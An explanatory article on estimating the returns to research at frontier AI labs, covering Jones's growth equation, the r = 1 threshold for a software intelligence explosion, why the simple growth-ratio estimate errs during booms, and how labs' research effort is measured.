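# Estimating the returns to research at frontier AI labs

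## Returns to research: definition and why the value 1 matters

Economists define the return to research as the number of doublings in a result for each doubling of research effort. For an AI company, it measures how much better the software gets when research effort doubles. Because the measure is proportional, economists can use it to compare fields as different as chess programs and crop yields. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and forecasts of whether this loop would speed itself up depend heavily on whether the return is above or below 1.

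A frontier lab is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names three inputs to a lab's research: human researchers, experiment compute (computing power for trying out ideas) and research inference compute (computing power for running AI systems that do research work). Research effort, R, is an index that combines them. The output is better software, which here includes training methods, model designs, data and code. It is usually measured by software efficiency, A, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a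 factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Labs also raise capability by buying more chips for training, but A does not include those gains.

### The law of motion

Most estimates start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models had predicted that more research would mean permanently faster growth, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts them. His modified model, applied to AI software, reads:

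g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

Here g_A is the continuously compounded annual growth rate of software efficiency, so tripling within a year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. It affects how fast efficiency grows, but whether that growth speeds up or slows down depends on the two exponents.

λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more effort at one moment. Picture a search party looking for a lost dog. Ten people cover more ground than five, but not twice as much, because some of them walk the same paths and some of the time goes on agreeing who takes which field. Research teams have the same trouble when two groups run the same experiment, and economists call it the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 1 there is no such waste, and doubling the effort doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace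 by only about 41%.

β (beta) measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as software improves. Someone picking apples clears the low branches first and then needs a ladder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two low branches that AI researchers have already cleared: removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. A lab can collect each of these gains only once. With β = 0.5, a lab whose software has become four times as efficient gets half the growth rate it used to get from the same effort.

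The return to research is the ratio of the two, r = λ/β. Tadepalli shows that Jones's equation implies that A^β grows in step with the running total of R^λ. If a lab doubles R and keeps it doubled, every new entry in that total is 2^λ times as large. Once the new entries dwarf the old ones, A^β is 2^λ times what it would otherwise have been, so A is larger by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or 2^r. This ratio therefore answers the opening question, because r is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, when effort doubles once. At r = 1, the lab ends up with software twice as efficient as it would have had on the same date without the extra effort. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 1.7, and at r = 1.2 it is about 2.3.

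This definition describes the long run. When effort first doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^λ, and the full effect builds up later, possibly much later. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The two definitions give the same number when effort grows at a constant rate. Under the same condition, an analyst can find r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

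### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without growth in compute. The definition holds compute fixed, even though labs buy more of it every year, because software improvements can take effect sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lab can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

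Suppose, then, that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of compute, c, stays the same. If software improvements halve the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore compute times efficiency:

R = c · A

Both Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* take this step. Substituting it into Jones's equation gives:

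g_A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c are constants, g_A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The exponent λ − β equals β(r − 1), so its sign depends only on whether r is above or below 1. If r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays where it is and efficiency grows exponentially. Below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but at an ever lower rate. (Ord uses the letter r for another quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point, but away from that point the two numbers agree only if β is 1.)

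Eth and Davidson explain the same idea without exponents. In their example, AI researchers write papers, and a certain number of papers doubles efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. The first doubling takes 2 months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, a workforce twice as large has three times the work, so the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes 1.5 months and the third is shorter again. Research gets harder in both cases, but r is above 1 in the second because the difficulty of each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

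The equation implies that, after full automation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last if r = 0.8 (λ = 0.4), and about 7% less time if r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6).

| Days per doubling of A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 100 | 107 | 115 | 123 | 132 | 187 | 1,393 |
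| r = 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| r = 1.2 | 100 | 93 | 87 | 81 | 76 | 54 | 747 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. From the same starting pace, that takes 3.8 years at r = 0.8 and two years at r = 1.2, a difference of less than a factor of two. The difference grows later. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 1,490 days, when A becomes infinite in the equation. At r = 0.8, A remains finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. He reads the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then.

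### What the threshold leaves open

AI can make research much faster without causing an explosion. The threshold of 1 concerns how the pace changes after automation, but automation itself may first bring a large jump. If AI labour multiplies research effort by ten and λ is 0.4, the pace immediately rises about two and a half times, whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson make a rough guess that full automation could cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time starts at one month and r is 0.7, they calculate that each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They call this outcome a "fizzle". A lab's report that AI has sped up its research is therefore not evidence that r exceeds 1.

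An r above 1 may not last either. The derivation treats λ and β as constants, and Chan and colleagues note that acceleration continues only "for as long as this condition holds". Eth and Davidson expect r to reach 0 eventually, because a fixed stock of hardware can presumably support only so much capability, but they see no good reason to place that limit just above the first systems able to do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how acceleration could stop sooner, in what they call a growth spurt. Some parts of AI software have little room to improve. If the code that drives the chips already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, no programmer can more than double it. AI may also improve one costly process very quickly but not another, until the second accounts for nearly all the remaining cost.

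Ord objects that Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a lab has to build and train a better system before that system can contribute to the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that if it never falls below some minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain per cycle. Efficiency can still grow faster than any exponential. In Jones's equation with constant exponents, by contrast, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the two ideas. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker idea that AI alone keeps progress speeding up.

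The speed of an explosion depends on the starting pace and β as well as on r, so two forecasters who agree that r is above 1 can still be years apart on timing. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 100 days, A becomes infinite after about 1,490 days if β is 0.5, but after about 950 days if β is 0.8. By the same equation, for progress to become ten times as fast as at the start, software efficiency must rise ten-billion-fold if β is 0.5, which takes 3.7 years, and just under two-million-fold if β is 0.8. It is quite possible that software would hit some limit before then, in which case an r of 1.2 would never produce a dramatic acceleration. Chan and colleagues work with returns between 1.2 and 1.9 and find that the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

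The step R = c · A is a strong assumption. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats as a separate input alongside cognitive labour. It also requires A to be the efficiency of running AI systems, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Epoch AI warns that some of the available data concern training efficiency instead, and for such data the value 1 loses some of its meaning.

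More fundamentally, the equation models growth in the number of AI researchers but not improvement in their quality. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. Tadepalli objects that if numbers can always make up for quality, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, AI never takes over every research task, and people hold progress back unless the share of tasks that only they can do shrinks fast enough. He therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and for the range of tasks AI can perform, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

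## The balanced growth formula and its error in a boom

Nobody can observe λ or β directly. Labs can count their researchers and chips, and outsiders can estimate how fast AI software improves, but analysts have to infer the exponents from the way effort and efficiency have moved together. The quickest estimate of r skips the exponents and divides one growth rate by the other:

r = g_A / g_R

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the formula gives 1. If effort triples while efficiency only doubles, it gives ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method. They consider it good enough for rough calculations because it requires only two average growth rates, which is also why it is the usual method for frontier labs. But the formula is correct only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. If a lab's research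 effort has recently begun to grow much faster, the answer is too low, and it can stay too low for years.

### Deriving the formula and its error

The formula rests on two assumptions. Jones's equation, g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ, has to hold with fixed values of θ, λ and β, and g_A has to stay the same from one year to the next. Most of the derivation needs only the equation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

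ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln R

The growth rate of any quantity is the rate at which its logarithm changes. Differentiating with respect to time therefore turns ln A into g_A and ln R into g_R, and the constant drops out:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

The left side is the proportional change per year in the pace of progress. Growth in effort raises the pace by λ · g_R a year. Growth in efficiency lowers it by β · g_A a year, because the lab uses up the easier improvements. When these two amounts are equal, the pace stays constant, and r = λ/β = g_A/g_R. Economists call this state a balanced growth path. Effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, though the two rates usually differ.

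When the two amounts differ, dividing by β · g_R and rearranging gives:

r = g_A/g_R + [(dg_A/dt)/g_A] / (β · g_R)

The last term is the error of the simple ratio. It is positive while progress accelerates, so the ratio understates r, and negative while progress slows, so the ratio overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues derive the underlying relation without assuming that λ and β are constant, so it holds at any given moment even if the exponents change over time.

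The sign of the error is useful even when its size is unknown. If the ratio is above 1 and progress is accelerating, the true r must also be above 1. If the ratio is below 1 and progress is slowing, r must be below 1. If the ratio is a little below 1 but progress is accelerating, r could be on either side of 1, depending on β.

A small change in the pace of progress is enough to matter. If β = 0.5 and a lab's effort triples every year, g_R is about 1.1. If the pace of progress then rises by 10% a year, the error term is 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18, and a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a true return of nearly 1.1. A 10% rise means, for example, that software efficiency triples in one year and grows 3.35-fold in the next. That change would be very hard to see in the data, since published estimates of g_A differ by far more. The correction also requires estimating dg_A/dt, the change between two values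 of g_A, each of which already depends on two uncertain levels of efficiency.

Drift in θ causes a similar error. Suppose that academics outside the lab publish ever more useful ideas, and the lab's researchers use them. The lab's own effort then accounts for only part of its progress, but the ratio is calculated as if that effort produced all of it, so r comes out too high. If θ rises by 10% a year and g_A is constant, the ratio is too high by the same 0.18.

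Constant growth is a fair assumption for a national economy. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, put US growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. He wrote that a constant trend fits reasonably well but is "only an approximation". When a growth rate changes by about a tenth in seventy years, the error term is close to zero. Frontier labs have no such record of steady growth.

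### A boom in numbers

An imaginary lab has exponents λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so its true return is λ/β = 1.2. For many years its research effort has grown at a rate of 0.2, or 22% a year, and the growth of its software efficiency has settled at a rate of 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, or 27% a year. An analyst who divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gets the correct return of 1.2.

Then investors offer the lab a lot of money, and its effort starts to triple every year. The growth rate of effort, g_R, jumps from 0.2 to 1.1 and stays there. On the first day of the boom, the lab has the same researchers and chips as the day before, so its software still improves at a rate of 0.24. But the ratio has already fallen to 0.24 / 1.1 = 0.22, because its denominator is 5.5 times as large.

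From that morning on, the relation between the growth rates has an exact solution, which is a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

g_A(t) = r · g_R / [1 + (k − 1) · e^(−λ · g_R · t)]

Here g_R is the new growth rate of effort, and k = 5.5 is the factor by which that rate jumped. The pace of progress climbs from 0.24 towards its new long-run value of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The speed of this climb depends on λ · g_R, which is 0.66 a year.

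| Years since the jump | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of efficiency, g_A | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| The same as a yearly multiple | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Ratio g_A/g_R | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Error term | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The ratio and the error term add up to 1.2 in every column. For more than four and a half years, an analyst who relied on the ratio alone would put this lab's return below 1 and expect its automated research to slow down. But Jones's equation with the same exponents implies that automated research there would speed itself up.

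The delay arises because each year's research adds to everything the lab has already found, as deposits add to a savings account. If someone who has saved for twenty years starts to raise her monthly deposit, her balance will grow only slightly faster at first, because the old balance is so large compared with the new deposits. In Jones's equation, A^β is the balance and R^λ is proportional to the deposit. After the first year of the boom, effort has tripled, the deposit has risen by 93%, and the balance has risen by 17%. The pace of progress depends on the deposit relative to the balance, so it has risen by only 65%, from 0.24 to 0.40. Research from before the boom still makes up 85% of the balance after one year, 47% after three and 17% after five.

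A real lab would not change its growth rate overnight. If g_R rises over several quarters, the ratio falls more gradually but is still too low. As long as g_R keeps rising, g_A never catches up with it.

Analysts rarely know the pace of progress at a single moment. They usually have an average over some period, and an average that includes the slow first months of a boom is lower still. For the imaginary lab, average growth in efficiency divided by average growth in effort is 0.46 over the first three years and 0.64 over the first five. Adding up the relation between the growth rates over the whole period gives an exact correction, which is easiest to state in doublings:

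r = (doublings of efficiency + doublings of the pace / β) / doublings of effort

In the first three years, the lab's efficiency doubles 2.19 times, its pace of progress doubles 1.76 times, and its effort doubles 4.76 times. The simple ratio is 2.19 / 4.76 = 0.46. This leaves out the increase in pace, which so far makes up most of the lab's response to the extra effort. Dividing the pace's 1.76 doublings by 0.5 gives 3.52, and adding this to the efficiency doublings raises the ratio to (2.19 + 3.52) / 4.76 = 1.2.

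After a boom, the error changes sign, and the ratio is too high. Suppose that the imaginary lab's progress has settled at 1.32 when funding becomes scarce, and that its effort then grows at a rate of only 0.3, or 35% a year. The new long-run pace of progress is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. A year later, efficiency is still growing at 0.92, and the ratio is 3.1. This error also lasts longer than the one in the boom. The gap between efficiency's doubling time and its long-run value halves every 1.05 years when effort triples annually, but only every 3.9 years when effort grows by 35%. Five years into the slowdown, the ratio is still 1.7. A single jump in effort also makes the ratio too high. If the lab doubles its effort overnight by absorbing a rival and then returns to its old growth of 22% a year, the pace of progress immediately rises from 0.24 to 0.36, and the ratio just after the jump is 1.8.

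Erdil and colleagues found an error of this second kind in data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. Tests grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%, a ratio of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to the full series, allowing for random jumps in progress, they estimated a return of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. With their fitted exponents, the equation implies that progress at 55% a year should slow by about 17% a year when testing grows this slowly. Some of the gap between the ratio and the fitted return may instead come from 2020, when the developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions and efficiency jumped. A plain average treats that jump as ordinary progress. Erdil and colleagues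 also warn that a different specification could overturn some of their findings on Stockfish. Still, the ratio puts Stockfish far above the threshold of 1, while the better method puts it slightly below, though too imprecisely to rule out a value of 1.

### What steady growth cannot reveal

The correction requires a value for β, which cannot be estimated from a lab on a balanced growth path. On such a path, λ · g_R = β · g_A, which determines only the ratio of λ to β. A lab with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 has the same steady growth as one with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75. Econometricians call this an identification problem, because no amount of such data can distinguish between the pairs.

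In a boom, the two labs differ greatly. The table shows the ratio g_A/g_R for three hypothetical labs, all with a true return of 1.2, whose effort growth jumps from 0.2 to 1.1.

| λ | β | Before the boom | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

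The ratio recovers within a few years if λ is high, because extra effort quickly speeds up progress, but it takes much longer if λ is low. Erdil and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method. They show that, if effort always rises, the ratio of average growth rates approaches the true r as λ becomes very large, and they warn that the ratio can mislead when λ is small.

Now suppose an analyst measures a ratio of 0.74 at a lab three years into the same boom. The true return is 0.91 if λ is 0.9, 1.2 if λ is 0.6, and almost 2 if λ is 0.3. A single reading is therefore compatible with both a fizzle and a rapid explosion. The analyst could distinguish these cases by how fast the lab's efficiency grew before the boom, since the rate would have been 0.18 in the first case, 0.24 in the second and 0.40 in the third. But this works only if the lab was on a balanced growth path at the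 time and someone measured its progress well enough to tell 20% a year from 27%.

Jones's equation is linear in the logarithms of the pace of progress, the level of efficiency and the level of effort. With enough dated observations, an ordinary linear regression can therefore estimate the exponents β and λ separately. It cannot do so if ln A and ln R rise together in a straight line, because then neither changes without the other in the data.

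Erdil and colleagues measured how serious this problem is in US economic data from 1948 to 2014. Over that period, the number of researchers and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) have a correlation of 0.974. They calculate that the 67 annual observations are worth about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. The Stockfish series are much less closely correlated, and for them they estimated λ and β separately with fairly small standard errors, with λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07).

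The uneven growth that makes the simple ratio inaccurate also makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. A boom at an AI lab would allow this in principle, but the Stockfish estimate used 255 dated values of efficiency and a daily count of tests, and frontier labs publish no comparable data.

A ratio of growth rates is also no evidence that effort causes progress, because any two exponentially growing quantities have one, even if they are unrelated. Erdil and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that the data reject λ = 0, meaning that effort makes no difference, before anyone uses a measure of effort for predictions. The US data do not reject it at conventional levels of significance. Causation may also run the other way, since organisations may put more effort into a field because it looks promising. Even a good statistical fit could then overstate or understate the effect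 of effort, and Erdil and colleagues did not find a usable way to correct for this.

### Adding up research instead of comparing growth rates

There is a form of Jones's equation that does not require balanced growth. Multiplying both sides by A^β and integrating from time 0 to time t gives:

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = β · θ · ∫ R^λ dt

In the savings account analogy, the left-hand side is the increase in the balance, and the integral on the right adds up the deposits made since time 0. The equation holds in both booms and slowdowns, provided that θ, λ and β stay fixed, but it requires three pieces of information that the simple ratio does not.

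One requirement is a dated series for research effort, because an average growth rate leaves out timing. If two labs each expand their effort 27-fold in three years, but one does most of its hiring in the first year and the other in the last, the lab that hired early will have done far more research by the end, yet the simple ratio would use the same figure for both labs' effort.

The analyst must also know the starting stock, which is the amount of research behind the software at time 0. If that stock is negligible, the equation simplifies, and β is the growth in the logarithm of cumulative research (the integral of R^λ) divided by the growth in the logarithm of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues point out that this shortcut works only if A^β at the first measurement after time 0 is already much larger than at time 0, and that this is hard to check without knowing β. For the imaginary lab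 with λ = 0.6, the shortcut fails badly because it leaves out the research done before the boom, which is nearly half of the research behind the year-three software. If the analyst knows λ and uses the efficiency figures for years three and five, but counts only the research done since the boom began, β comes out at 0.72 and the return at 0.83.

Finally, the analyst needs a value for λ. Suppose the analyst knows the lab's efficiency at three dates: 1 at the start of the boom, 4.56 after three years and 33 after five. Dividing the equation for the first five years by the equation for the first three removes θ, leaving β as the only unknown besides λ. With the correct λ of 0.6, the solution is β = 0.5 and r = 1.2. If the analyst instead assumes that no research is ever duplicated (λ = 1), the same data give β = 1.02 and r = 0.98, which is below the threshold. Assuming λ = 0.3 gives a return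 of about 4, and all three versions fit the three data points perfectly.

A fourth dated value of efficiency would also determine λ if the data had no noise. Erdil and colleagues put the minimum at three periods with known efficiency growth and a known effort series, or four if the model includes even a simple noise term. With fewer observations, they recommend Bayesian methods, in which the analyst starts with a wide range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the available data. This produces a range for r that depends partly on the starting ranges. The range for r shows how much of the answer comes from assumptions about λ.

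### The formula as a benchmark

Cunningham and colleagues use the simple ratio in their paper of September 2026, although they state that it is exact only on a balanced growth path. They take both efficiency and effort to triple every year and obtain a return of 1. They defend the formula as a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has been steady in the past. The use of AI systems for coding inside the labs has risen steeply in 2026, and they note that g_R must now be much higher than before. They leave this increase out to compare like with like, since their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024.

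This defence works only if "smooth" means a constant pace of progress, which the formula requires. In the imaginary boom, efficiency rises along a curve without a kink, but the ratio is still wrong by a factor of more than three after a year. Whether the pace of AI software progress appears constant depends on the method used to measure it.

Even constant growth in efficiency is not enough if the growth rate of effort rises. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the growth rate of effort rises from 0.55 to 1.1. The formula then gives a return of 2 before the change and 1 after it. Jones's equation with fixed constants cannot produce this pattern unless both exponents are zero, because faster growth in effort must eventually speed up efficiency growth. An analyst who found this pattern would have to conclude that someone had mismeasured effort or efficiency, that θ had fallen, or that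 the equation was wrong. The defence therefore requires both effort and efficiency to grow steadily over the same years.

Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold in the future if AI systems that improve AI push growth off the balanced path, and they list measuring the return off that path as a task for later work. Under full automation, the formula would give no information about the return. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, then R = c · A, so effort grows at the same rate as efficiency and the ratio g_A/g_R is always 1, whatever the true return. The formula would therefore give an estimate of 1 both for a lab with r = 1.2, whose progress is speeding up, and for a lab with r = 0.8, whose progress is slowing down. The error term in this case equals r − 1, so an analyst could tell the two labs apart only by measuring whether their progress was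 accelerating or decelerating.

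## Measuring research effort at frontier labs

No frontier lab publishes a figure for its research effort, so outsiders have to estimate g_R, the denominator of the ratio, from scattered facts about staff, chips and money. A lab that doubles its researchers and triples its experiment compute has multiplied its effort by between two and three, depending on how much each input contributes.

### From spending to effort

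Cunningham and colleagues take an average of the growth rates of the inputs and weight each one by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L stands for human researchers, E for experiment compute and K for research inference compute. The three cost shares, S, add up to 1.

Strictly, the weights should be elasticities, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when one input rises by 1%. Nobody has measured these, but cost shares can replace them if the lab does its research at the lowest possible cost. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. At those levels, 1% more staff costs $7 million, which would buy 0.7% more compute. If OpenAI minimizes its costs, it shifts money between staff and compute until an extra $7 million would help research equally in either. Then 1% more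 staff is worth as much as 0.7% more compute, so the elasticities are in the ratio 7 to 10, the same as the costs.

To turn the ratio into weights, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling every input doubles R. The elasticities then add up to 1, so they are 0.41 for staff and 0.59 for compute. The assumption is harmless because R is an index without a natural unit. If doubling staff and compute produces less than twice the progress, λ accounts for the difference.

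There is a second route to g_R that uses total spending. Growth in spending is growth in quantities plus growth in prices, so an analyst can subtract the price part:

g_R = g_spend − g_prices

Suppose a lab with the same cost shares triples its research spending in a year, while the price of computing falls by 30% and pay per researcher rises by 10%. Its input prices have fallen by about 16% on average, so its research effort has grown 3.6-fold. Adjusting for ordinary inflation of 3% instead would give 2.9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' pay does not. They also know of no series that tracks a lab's research spending over time, so this method is mostly theoretical for now.

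Rising pay also makes it harder to infer research effort from spending on researchers. If two labs bid against each other for the same hundred people and pay doubles, spending doubles without anyone doing more research, whereas effort does grow if pay doubles because a lab has replaced beginners with experts. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, and separately for researchers and engineers, partly so that an index could include them as separate inputs.

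### Why cost shares may mislead

The argument from cost minimisation fits frontier labs poorly during a boom, because it assumes that a lab knows what each input is worth, can buy a little more or less of it at any time, and pays a price that anyone can look up.

Researchers receive much of their pay as equity, which salary figures leave out. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that salary makes up 40% of total compensation. Under that assumption, if OpenAI's $700 million covers only salaries, total pay was $1,750 million, and staff's share of costs rises from 41% to 64%. This estimate also depends on how one values equity in a private company, since the share price may double within the year.

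Hiring takes time. A lab that wants 500 more good researchers at the going rate may find only 200, and those need months of training from colleagues who would otherwise be doing research. One more researcher is then worth more to the lab than a year's pay, so staff's share of costs understates the elasticity of research output with respect to staff.

For compute, the cost share can be too high or too low. A lab that commits to a data centre two years ahead may have more chips than it can use well when it opens, which makes the share too high. In a shortage, an extra chip is worth more than its price, so the share is too low.

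OpenAI's figures show how chips can change use while the total barely moves. On 7 August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Presumably researchers had ranked much of this substitute work lower, or they would have been doing it already. An index based on compute would show almost no change in effort that week.

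Cunningham and colleagues reply that cost shares remain informative even when a lab does not minimise costs perfectly, because they show what the lab believes each input is worth. This is a fair answer to the worry that managers make mistakes, but it is much weaker against hiring limits and long contracts, since a lab can know what another researcher is worth and still be unable to hire one.

### What the data show

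Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total headcount at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu's data give the same range for total headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Their data come from PitchBook, a business database that has roughly one figure per company per year and does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They note that this does not affect their estimates if the ratio between the two groups stays constant.

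The proportion of employees who are researchers may well have changed, since these companies were building large consumer businesses over the same years. If a lab grows from 500 employees to 1,500 while the proportion of researchers falls from 60% to 40%, its headcount triples but its number of researchers only doubles, from 300 to 600. Company data would not necessarily settle this. OpenAI, for instance, uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

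Estimates of growth in research compute usually use the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Many companies own those chips and also use them to serve customers, so a single lab's experiment compute may grow at a different rate. It grows more slowly than the world total if the lab's chatbot takes up a rising share of its chips, and faster if the lab's share of the world's chips grows. Another possible measure is the compute used to train notable models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues.

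The division of a lab's compute between experiments and final training runs is also uncertain. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Cunningham and colleagues report that *Final Training Runs Account for a Minority of R&D Compute Spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Another group found similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models. But Whitfill and Wu use a report by The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training compute, which would put research at 25% of the total.

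The two figures are probably based on different definitions of an experiment. Epoch AI's estimate counts all training as experiments unless it directly shaped the weights (the learned parameters) of a public product. A company may well record a large trial run as training in its accounts. If so, the $1,000 million leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on experiments. At a ratio of one to three, research and training compute together cost $4,000 million, and 90% of that is $3,600 million.

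The table shows how much these choices matter. It assumes that experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and ignores AI labour.

| Reading of OpenAI's 2024 spending | Cost share of staff | Yearly growth of effort if staff doubles | If staff triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700M pay, $1,000M experiments | 41% | 2.7× | 3.2× |
| $1,750M pay including equity, $1,000M experiments | 64% | 2.4× | 3.1× |
| $700M pay, $3,600M experiments | 16% | 3.0× | 3.2× |
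| $1,750M pay, $3,600M experiments | 33% | 2.8× | 3.2× |

The cost share of staff varies by a factor of four, but the growth of effort only varies between 2.4- and 3.2-fold, because it is a weighted average of two similar growth rates. The growth rate of compute affects the result more. If experiment compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with training runs, the shares in the first row imply that effort grows between 3.2- and 3.8-fold. The last row agrees with an earlier estimate, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

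The common assumption that research effort roughly tripled each year up to 2025 holds despite most of the doubts about cost shares. A bigger concern is that the growth rates may be for the wrong quantities, such as total staff instead of researchers, or the world's chips instead of those one lab uses for experiments.

Labs could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute across uses, and the capital share of research spending, and describes all three as relatively straightforward. It also suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for the last two, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Spending on training data is another gap. Cunningham and colleagues list it among a lab's research costs, but they have hardly any estimates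 of it and leave it out of their effort index.

### AI labour

Until recently an analyst could ignore the third input. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, and considered only 2024 borderline. By the summer of 2026 that assumption was no longer safe. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Internal use of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) by the company's AI agents grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

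A hundredfold increase sounds as if it must overwhelm everything else in the index. Whether it does depends on the level of the share, which OpenAI did not disclose. Suppose that coding inference made up 5% of OpenAI's research spending at the end of the six months, and 0.05% at the start. Growing 100-fold in half a year is a rate of 2 × ln 100, or 9.2 a year. Research compute as a whole was growing too, and at 3.3-fold a year that adds another 1.2. The input therefore grew at a rate of 10.4, and its contribution to g_R is this rate times its cost share:

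| Cost share used | Value | Contribution to g_R |
|---|---|---|
| Opening share | 0.05% | 0.005 |
| Log-mean share | 1.07% | 0.11 |
| Closing share | 5% | 0.52 |

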